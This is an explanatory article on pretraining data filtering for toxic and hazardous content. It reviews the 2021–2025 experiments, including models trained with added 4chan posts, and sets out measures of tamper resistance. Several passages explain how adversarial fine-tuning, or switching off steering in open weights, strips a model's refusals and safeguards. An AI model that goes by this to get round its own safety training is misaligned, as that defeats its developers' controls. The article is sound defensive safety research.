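# Does the trade-off found in filtering toxic text also apply to filtering hazardous scientific knowledge?

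## How training-data filters work and what they are meant to prevent

Pretraining data filtering removes selected text from a language model's training corpus so that the model never learns from it. Developers first used it widely against toxic text, meaning rude, hateful or abusive language, which they usually score with an automatic classifier. From 2025, several research groups tried it on hazardous knowledge, meaning precise scientific or technical facts that could help someone cause mass harm. They study this knowledge through harmless stand-ins, such as ordinary medical knowledge.

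Developers usually combine filtering with other safety work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam filtered sexual content and personal data out of its pretraining corpus, then trained it separately for safety. They left filters tailored to individual harms for later.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Nobody picks which facts the model should learn. If the corpus contains virology papers, the model learns some virology because doing so improves its predictions. *Shaping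 capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes models as gaining abilities "essentially indiscriminately" during pretraining.

Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Developers show it examples of good answers, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. In refusal training, which is part of this stage, the examples show the model declining harmful requests.

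Those examples teach the model when to decline, but it can learn this without losing the facts it declines to give. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, called the result a "wrapper", a minimal change on top of abilities that remain largely intact. If that is right, a little further training can remove the wrapper and quickly restore the old ability, because the model is reusing something it already has.

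The wrapper account is probably incomplete. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which fine-tuning (any further training of an already trained model) added new abilities, a change that is hard to call superficial. It is less clear that fine-tuning can also remove abilities, since pretrained models are rather resistant to forgetting. Some post-training methods target the knowledge itself. Unlearning tries to remove it, and circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on harmful content. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that post-training tools of all kinds have struggled to change internal knowledge deeply enough to stop fine-tuning from recovering it.

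Filtering tries to avoid the problem by keeping the model from learning the material. The blog post accompanying EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* paper gives the example of a model that never learned how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to be much help in making one even if it never refuses. This protection covers only knowledge stored in the model's parameters. A model can still get the missing material from an online search tool, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

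### How a filter decides what to remove

The simplest filters block listed web addresses or drop every document that contains a listed word. Word lists take little compute to run over hundreds of millions of documents, but they ignore context. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that one common insult in a collection of historical newspapers always referred to female dogs or other animals. The same problem arises with scientific terms, since "pathogen" appears in food-hygiene leaflets as well as in weapons research.

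A classifier handles context better than a keyword list. It is a smaller model that developers train on labelled examples of wanted and unwanted text, and it gives each new document a score, such as a number between 0 and 1. It also makes mistakes, particularly on text unlike its training examples. Arnett and colleagues tried a toxicity classifier built for modern web text and found that it tended to give higher scores to old documents with many capital letters. A classifier also takes more computation than a word search, so O'Brien and colleagues designed a two-step filter that uses one only on documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. Most documents contain fewer and pass without further checks.

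Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous and 9,900 are harmless. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, because it then also removes documents with lower scores.

| Remove documents scoring above | Hazardous removed | Hazardous left in | Harmless removed | Precision | Recall |
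|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 85 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 392 | 20% | 98% |

Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous (60 out of 75 in the first row). Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removed (60 out of 100). A harmless document that the filter removes is a false positive, and a hazardous one that it leaves in the corpus is a false negative.

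The last few hazardous documents are the hardest to remove without also losing many harmless ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 removes 13 more hazardous documents and 307 more harmless ones, or about 24 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Precision falls so far partly because hazardous text is rare. Even the strictest setting here discards only about 4% of the harmless documents, but these will tend to be the ones that most resemble hazardous text. The harmless documents lost to a filter for dangerous biology will therefore be mainly ordinary biology.

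Where to set the threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) used a filter to collect medical training text, where missing some of it did little damage, and chose a threshold of 0.9, which gave a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.8. A safety filter with that recall would leave a fifth of the target text in the corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead used a keyword filter for text about AI that was built to miss as little as possible, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. A common compromise is the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which weighs the two equally. Equal weighting is a questionable default when one mistake does much more harm than the other. In the invented table, it would select the top row, which leaves 40 hazardous documents in the corpus.

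It is uncertain how much a missed document matters, but one worry is that a model that learns efficiently needs only a few to learn the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also stress in *DETER* that any filter relies on an estimate of which text will teach that subject, and the model may still learn some of it from text that looked innocent. Filters also differ in how much they remove. Document-level filtering removes a whole article because of one bad paragraph, whereas token-level filtering removes only the words and word pieces that carry the unwanted content.

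### Tampering, and how researchers measure a safeguard

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor requests and block suspicious ones. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and it cannot recall the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Any safeguard inside a published model therefore has to survive adversarial fine-tuning, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also sets out this requirement. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to restore what a safeguard removed, for example on harmful questions with compliant answers or on papers from the restricted subject.

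Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. A hospital or software firm that adapts a model to its own documents does not intend this, but the extra training shifts the parameters that produce refusals, and the suppressed behaviour may return. Filtering has an advantage here in theory, because harmless documents are unlikely to supply hazardous facts that the model never learned.

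Tamper resistance is how much further training a safeguard withstands before it fails. Glarou and Jaggi measure it by fine-tuning a model on text from the forbidden subject and counting the tokens needed for it to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. An attacker with enough good data and computing power can in principle teach a filtered model anything the original developer could have. A safeguard therefore only delays such an attacker, and it is useful to compare safeguards by how much training they withstand.

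For harmful behaviour, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 7% success rate per attempt would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52.

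For knowledge, researchers mostly use multiple-choice tests. WMDP-Bio, the most common one in this field, asks about biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous itself, and offers four answers to each question. Somebody who knows nothing and picks at random is right one time in four, so complete ignorance scores about 25%, not zero. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

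*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4,

which makes *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 40% thus corresponds to knowing only a fifth of the answers. Small departures from 25% are mostly noise: on a test of 1,000 questions a pure guesser will usually land between 22% and 28%. The formula also assumes that the wrong options give nothing away. If the correct answer tends to be the longest, a model can beat 25% without any biology.

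Researchers use a linear probe to test whether a model can tell hazardous text from harmless text, which neither measure shows. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Researchers leave the model unchanged, collect its activations *h* on labelled examples, and look for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score *w*·*h* + *b* separates the two groups. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the distinction in a form that a simple classifier can use.

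Even if a probe finds the distinction, the model may not use it when it writes its answer, as Barez and colleagues emphasise. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise. One check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that it cannot detect.

### The trade-off and two questions

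Filtering bad text out of a model's pretraining data tends to make the model produce less of it. It may also make the model worse at recognising such text and at responding well when a user brings it up.

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) summarizes evidence that filtering toxic text lowers the risk of toxic output but weakens a model's ability to identify toxicity. Filtering hazardous science could involve a similar trade-off. Rathi and Radford describe a general worry that a model may need to know the undesired material in order to respond to it properly, for instance by refusing. But the findings on toxicity may not carry over, because abusiveness is a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, while the recipe for a weapon is a body of particular facts.

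Two questions therefore need separate answers: whether the effects of filtering survive fine-tuning better than post-trained safeguards do, and whether the filtered model can still recognise and refuse a hazardous request.

A model that still lacks hazardous knowledge after a long attack won't necessarily handle hazardous requests well, and the reverse is also true. A filtered model might withstand the attack but answer hazardous questions confidently and wrongly, or refuse anything that sounds even vaguely biological. An unfiltered model with good refusal training might recognise and refuse every hazardous request, but fine-tuning could remove those refusals. A model may also recognise a hazardous request without refusing it, since a probe may detect the distinction between hazardous and harmless requests inside a model that still answers both. A fair test of how a model handles hazardous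 requests has to include harmless ones too, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

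## Removing toxic web text in the 2023 Pretrainer's Guide experiments

In 2021, two research groups reported that making a language model less toxic also made it worse at handling text by and about minority groups. In 2023, a larger set of experiments in the Pretrainer's Guide found that removing toxic web text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxic text. Later papers often cite this result when they warn against filtering. The Pretrainer's Guide models were small by today's standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

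### The 2021 findings

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large corpus of English web pages, after removing every document whose toxicity score exceeded a threshold. The scores, which range from 0 to 1, came from Perspective API, a free classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. The researchers then gave each model the openings of web texts and sampled 25 continuations of each. When the opening was toxic, the model trained on unfiltered data produced at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time, compared with 41% for the model trained on the most heavily filtered data.

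Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text in general, though more so for some kinds of text than others. With the strictest filter, loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. It rose more on text about female actors than about male actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what linguists call White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, it rose most on text about Hispanic Americans.

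Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern without changing the pretraining data. They tried four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 medium after it had been trained, including further training on non-toxic comments and steering its output during generation. One steering method raised perplexity, another measure of poor prediction, 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues attributed the pattern to the labelled comments that all four methods used. Annotators often mistake African-American English for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately often in comments labelled toxic. The data-management survey by Wang and colleagues cites this paper as evidence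 about cleaning training corpora, which Xu and colleagues did not test, although a corpus filter that relies on the same kind of labels could well inherit the bias.

### How Longpre and colleagues tested filtering

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the corpus's age, sources or filtering. They used C4 and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 sources, including books, computer code, court filings and biomedical papers.

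The Pretrainer's Guide used Perspective API to filter toxic text at five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. The loosest removed 2.3% of C4 and 0.9% of the Pile, and the strictest removed about 40% of each. An inverse filter removed the 7.8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, leaving a higher concentration of toxic text.

Similar toxicity thresholds select very different shares of C4 in the two papers. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, whereas about 24% of the copy that Longpre and colleagues used scored above 0.5. The usual version of C4 leaves out any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. Longpre and colleagues had put those pages back, which probably explains much of the gap.

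The Pretrainer's Guide tested toxicity identification by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples from three datasets and then scoring it on examples it had not seen. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, Toxigen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups, and DynaHate contains hate speech that its creators collected in successive rounds to be hard for classifiers. The score is the percentage chance that a model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50.

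The Pretrainer's Guide tested toxic generation without fine-tuning the models. Each model generated 25 continuations of each opening, toxic or harmless, and the researchers recorded how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective API. For a separate set of prompts that mention a gender, race or religion, they recorded the average share of toxic responses.

### What the filters changed

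The table gives the results for C4 and the Pile. Higher is better on the four identification tests, and lower is better on the three generation tests.

| Corpus and filter | Data removed | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Toxic openings | Harmless openings | Identity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, inverse filter | 7.8% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% |
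| C4, unfiltered | 0% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% |
| C4, threshold 0.95 | 2.3% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 84.3% | 41.9% | 3.9% |
| C4, threshold 0.7 | 14.2% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% |
| C4, threshold 0.3 | 39.2% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Pile, unfiltered | 0% | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.9% | 44.4% | 4.6% |
| Pile, threshold 0.95 | 0.9% | 90.6 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 85.6% | 43.9% | 4.6% |
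| Pile, threshold 0.3 | 39.9% | 88.4 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 78.5% | 31.4% | 2.2% |

The strictest filter on C4 roughly halved toxic output, averaged across the three generation tests, and lowered the identification scores by about 5%. That drop looks small partly because guessing already scores 50. The margin above 50 fell by about 12% on average, and by a quarter on the fourth round of DynaHate. These losses remained after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on labelled toxic text, so a small amount of further training would probably not have removed them.

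Many of the smaller differences could be noise, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. Their paper gives two different sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model, with 91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames and 89.0 and 87.4 on the third round of DynaHate. A gap of one or two points between models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The trend is better evidence because it is consistent. On both corpora, average identification fell with every step to a stricter threshold. The inverse-filtered model also beat both sets of unfiltered scores on all four tests. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) extended this work and found that toxic pretraining data made models easier to detoxify afterwards.

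The old list of obscene words did worse than the classifier. It removed 21% of C4 and lowered average identification by 1.8%, the same loss as with a classifier threshold of 0.5. But it cut toxic output by only 26%, compared with 35% for the classifier.

The generation figures are also weakened by the use of Perspective API both to select the training text and to score the output. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticises this circularity across the field. If Perspective API wrongly scores a word as toxic, a filter based on it removes documents containing that word, and the resulting model gets a better score just by using the word less. Human raters in a study by Welbl and colleagues also found filtered models less toxic, which suggests that the improvement was real. After strong detoxification, however, they judged most of the outputs with very high Perspective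 scores to be harmless. About 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 from the most heavily filtered model contained the word "gay".

Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective API processed only the first 501 characters of each text. If Longpre and colleagues submitted whole documents, their filter would have missed abuse after that point, especially in the Pile, whose documents are on average 2.4 times as long as those in C4. This might be one reason the strictest filter reduced toxic output less on the Pile than on C4.

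Nobody can now reproduce the original scores exactly. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change, and when other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. These problems affect the identification scores less, because those scores depend on the labels in the three datasets.

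Filtering toxic text from C4 also hurt performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. Across about thirty question-answering datasets, Longpre and colleagues found that the average score fell by 1.2% at a threshold of 0.7 and by 2.7% at 0.3. They suggested that the models might have had less text to learn from. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter also removed text, yet the average rose by 1.7%. Documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average and tended to be better written, so the toxicity filter probably removed useful prose as well as abuse.

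### Why recognition and generation fell together

During pretraining, a model learns both to recognise abuse and to write it by predicting the next token. To predict how an insulting post continues, it helps to identify who the target is, which words are slurs and whether the tone is hostile or joking. The model can use the same internal features to continue the post or, after some fine-tuning, to classify it. If the corpus contains few such posts, the model is less likely to develop those features.

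The 2021 results from Welbl and colleagues fit this explanation. Their filtered model became much worse at predicting toxic text in particular. They also trained a linear probe to detect toxicity, and its F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest filter. They discussed this loss of recognition only in a short paragraph.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. It continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on a mixture in which toxic Reddit discussions made up about 5% of the tokens. One version of the model received the toxic sentences as context but was not trained to predict them. It was still trained to predict the harmless sentences that followed, which is easier for a model that understands the abuse. Linear probes detected toxicity better in this model than in one trained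 normally on the same discussions, and it wrote significantly less toxic text. Adding only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition. The link between recognizing toxic text and writing it therefore seems to come largely from the training objective, and developers can weaken the link by changing that objective. Filtering alone cannot do this because it also removes the toxic sentences from the context.

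Longpre and colleagues found that models' toxic output and their ability to identify toxic text also fell together when text was not selected by toxicity. When they left out books, which made up 7% of the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2% and identification fell by 1.3%. Books had the highest concentration of profane and sexual content of any source.

Books also help to explain why a quality filter, surprisingly, increased toxic output. Longpre and colleagues borrowed a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model, which keeps web pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites. Removing the lowest-scoring 27% of C4 raised toxic output by 11% and toxicity identification by 1.2%. (One caption in the paper reports a fall in identification, but the figures beneath it and the main text show a rise.) Well-written text can be full of swearing, sex and violence, and the toxic documents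 in both corpora had higher average quality than the rest.

However, when the researchers removed the highest-quality pages instead, the models' toxic output rose by almost 10% and they became slightly worse at identifying toxic text, so quality cannot explain all of the results. The two abilities can move in opposite directions, and a change in one does not reliably predict a change in the other.

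### What the experiments left untested

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise a model's ability to identify toxic text during pretraining and to curb toxic output afterwards. Meta reasoned similarly about its open-weight Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company left toxic data in the pretraining corpus partly to help with later tasks such as hate speech detection and partly to avoid accidentally filtering out demographic groups. It warned that the pretrained models needed further safety work before deployment.

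The Pretrainer's Guide experiments could not show whether that later work would succeed. Longpre and colleagues did not train any of their models to refuse requests or to act as chat assistants, so they could not compare how well models trained on filtered and unfiltered data learn to decline a request. They also did not try to restore toxic behaviour by adversarial fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models only to teach them a test task, and they measured toxic output before that fine-tuning.

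The Pretrainer's Guide did not filter hazardous science. Its closest experiments left whole academic sources out of the Pile to study general performance. A model trained without the Pile's biomedical papers, about 15% of the data, scored 5.8% lower on biomedical questions, while its toxicity identification hardly changed. The paper did not test whether the model had become worse at recognising what a biomedical question was about, which would have been the counterpart of the toxicity result. Removing a source did not always remove its subject from the data. A model trained without the Pile's collection of academic papers did slightly better on academic questions, whereas one trained without the general web crawl did 5.9% worse on them. Longpre and colleagues suspected that ordinary web pages and books already covered much of the material in the academic papers.

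## Adding 4chan posts to pretraining in the 2025 Olmo-1B experiments

Longpre and colleagues never tested their advice to keep toxic text in the pretraining data and curb toxic output afterwards. Kenneth Li, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University tested it in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to a small model's pretraining data, then tried several treatments to make the model less toxic. When 4chan posts made up 10% of the data, the untreated model was more toxic than one trained only on clean data. With each treatment they tried, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment.

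As described earlier, post-training tends to hide an ability without removing it. The Harvard group therefore reasoned that if developers cannot remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, they might do better to strengthen it, so that the model represents toxicity clearly enough for them to find and suppress it.

### Superposition and entanglement

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Models seem to represent many features of the text, such as its language or its hostility, as directions in that space. A model usually has far more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular and some must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

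In ordinary use, a model can tolerate a good deal of overlap between feature directions. Any one sentence involves only a few features, and according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), such sparse activity can keep typical interference small. Overlap becomes a problem when somebody wants to change only one feature. Pushing the activations away from "toxic" also pushes them along every direction that overlaps with it, whether or not those features are relevant to the sentence.

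The Harvard group measured this problem with a quantity they call entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, written as a vector of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all *j* ≠ *i*.

The dot product is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The sign doesn't matter in the formula because opposite directions are as hard to change independently as identical ones.

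A crowded space puts a floor under entanglement. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound says that the largest overlap is at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

For 12 features in 4 dimensions this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. To see where the number comes from, add up the squared overlaps of all 144 ordered pairs, including each feature paired with itself. The total is smallest when the directions use the four dimensions equally, and it is then 12²/4 = 36. The self-pairings account for 12 of that, since each feature overlaps perfectly with itself. The other 132 pairs share the remaining 24, which is an average of 0.18 each, and the square root of 0.18 is about 0.43. At least one pair must overlap by that much. (Twelve directions cannot all be equally far apart in four dimensions, so even the best real arrangement has a largest overlap of 0.5.)

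Those numbers come from a toy model, a four-layer network with only four dimensions in its main stream of activations. Its data came from three artificial sources, each producing its own repeating sequences from the same four symbols, for 12 features in all. The researchers varied one source's share of the data and trained the network ten times on each mix. When that source was scarce, its features were more entangled than the others. Their entanglement dropped sharply as the source's share grew, approaching the other features' average of around 0.8. That average is still far above the floor, so even the well-represented features overlapped heavily.

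By analogy, a corpus with little toxic text should give a model a toxicity direction that overlaps with more common, unrelated features. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides some independent evidence that frequency matters. It found that linear representations of factual relations, such as which city is the capital of France, formed consistently once the paired terms had appeared together about 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-parameter model. Toxicity is much more diffuse than a pair of names, so these thresholds are of little use for estimating how much toxic text a corpus would need.

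### Pretraining on a mixture of C4 and 4chan

For the main experiment, the Harvard group pretrained Olmo-1B models on mixtures of clean text from C4 and toxic text from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They held the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

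Holding the clean text constant avoids a problem with the filtering experiments, where a stricter filter also left the model with less training text. A smaller problem remains, because the models with more 4chan text trained on more text overall. To check for this, the researchers compared models at equal numbers of training tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% 4chan text and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing scores 25%, so all of these models were not far above chance, and the test could hardly have detected damage to specialised knowledge.

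The models became steadily better at judging whether Toxigen examples were toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, in line with what Longpre and colleagues had found. The Harvard group then took two of the models, the clean one and the one with 25% 4chan text, and trained a linear probe for toxicity on each of their 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The probes were trained using 8,960 Toxigen texts with human labels. They were slightly more accurate on average in the 4chan model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, which mattered more for what followed.

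This is modest evidence for the theory. A higher probe score is also not the same as lower entanglement, which the group measured only in the toy network. Measuring it in Olmo-1B would require knowing the directions of the model's other features. The paper's claim that toxic data made toxicity "less entangled" in a real language model is therefore an inference from the probe scores and the analogy with the toy network.

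### Steering the models away from toxicity

Activation steering changes a model's output without further training. Most versions start from pairs of examples, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes, with one member of each pair showing a behaviour and the other showing its opposite or absence. From these the researchers estimate a direction *d*. While the model is writing, they replace its activations *h* with

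*h*′ = *h* + *αd*,

where *α* sets the strength of the push. The Harvard group used a variant called inference-time intervention on 30 of the attention heads, at strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

An accurate probe does not guarantee that steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B contained information about five families of factual concepts, but steering at that layer had no effect. The steering results from Olmo-1B therefore matter more than the probe results.

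The Harvard group tested each model on 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of incomplete texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much each treatment damaged the model's general ability to predict language. Lower is better in every column.

| Pretraining data | Treatment | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
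|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction in the prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
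| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss than at the same steering strength, because strong enough steering would suppress toxicity in any model by ruining its output. The clean model with medium steering scored 28.31 on Toxigen at a loss of 2.72. The 4chan model with weak steering scored 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, so it was much less toxic and slightly better at predicting text.

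The results on RealToxicityPrompts were less impressive. The same two models scored almost equally, at 20.41 and 20.09, although the 4chan model still had the lower loss. With stronger steering, the clean model scored lower than the 4chan model (13.33 against 14.28) but had a slightly higher loss (2.88 against 2.85). The researchers trained their probes on Toxigen and probably took the steering directions from the same probes. If so, part of the large gain on Toxigen may be specific to that kind of text.

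Strong steering brought the 4chan model's toxicity close to zero on Toxigen, but its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23. Its perplexity therefore rose from about 14 to about 25, roughly equivalent to choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens instead of 14. At the same setting, the clean model's loss rose by less than half as much. This fits poorly with the theory, since a less entangled direction should let developers steer harder with fewer side effects. The same setting may steer one model more strongly than the other, which would explain the discrepancy, but the paper does not examine this.

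The simplest treatment, a written instruction to avoid toxic content, gave some of the most convincing results. It cut the 4chan model's RealToxicityPrompts score by almost half but did not lower the clean model's, and it barely changed the loss of either model. An alternative without any 4chan text was to label every pretraining text as toxic or non-toxic and then prompt the trained model for non-toxic text. This came close on Toxigen, scoring 18.99 at a loss of 2.73, but hardly helped on RealToxicityPrompts.

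Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then climbed again, but stayed below the level of the model trained without 4chan text. The models' ability to recognise toxic text kept improving up to 25%, so a clearer concept of toxicity can't fully explain the results. Presumably the tendency to write abuse eventually grows faster than the ability to suppress it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

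Steering is still an unusual way to make a model safe, so the Harvard group also tried two standard post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Share of 4chan text | SFT: Toxigen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
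|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

With SFT, adding 10% 4chan text lowered the Toxigen score by less than two points, which could be noise because each mixture had only two training runs. With DPO, it lowered the score by more than eleven points and more than halved toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, while loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. The benefit of DPO was largest with 10% to 15% 4chan text and had started to shrink at 20%.

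The gap between SFT and DPO might come from the rejected answers, which only DPO includes. A model that represents toxicity well could learn that these answers tend to be ruder. The Harvard group did not test this explanation. The preference data also had no particular focus on toxicity, which may be why DPO did so little for the clean model.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a similar contrast with different text in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They gave copies of one partly trained OLMo-2-1B model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical SFT, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. Identical DPO on general preference data then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy,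 but by only 24.0 points in the other. So pretraining on text about harm can change how a model responds to later training, even when refusal rates are similar after SFT.

Lu and colleagues found that the protection worked only when the harmful scenarios came last, and that it nearly disappeared when they made up a tiny fraction of all the training so far. The Harvard group did not vary when the model saw the 4chan posts. Their models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, whereas large open models train on trillions. These experiments don't show whether 10% would still be a good proportion at that scale, or whether a much smaller one would be enough.

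### Adversarial prompts and published weights

The Harvard group also tested the models with adversarial prompts built around 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%.

The 7.5-point gap between the steered models amounts to 15 requests, which could easily be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict text far more than the other model's, and a model damaged in this way may fail to give a harmful answer because it struggles to give any coherent answer.

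Later work has sometimes overstated this result. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites the Harvard paper as showing that filtering can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. But the clean model complied slightly less often before steering, and more often only when both models were steered.

A further problem is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the instruction or switch off the steering. They then have the untreated model, which the 4chan text made worse on both toxicity tests. DPO changes the weights, so removing its effect takes some training. The Harvard group did not try this, and their experiments did not measure tamper resistance. They show that a developer who controls how a model runs can make it less toxic more easily if its pretraining data included some toxic text.

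### Evidence from other models and other kinds of text

The results come from one small model and one extreme forum, so they don't justify the Harvard group's claim to have given "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. The group called 25% an exaggerated proportion and told developers to find the right amount by experiment. 4chan posts differ from ordinary web pages in style as well as toxicity, and none of the mixtures contained harmless forum posts for comparison. However, adding only harmless sentences did not help in the Reddit experiment on OLMo 1B, which makes it more likely that the abuse in the 4chan posts, rather than their style, made the difference.

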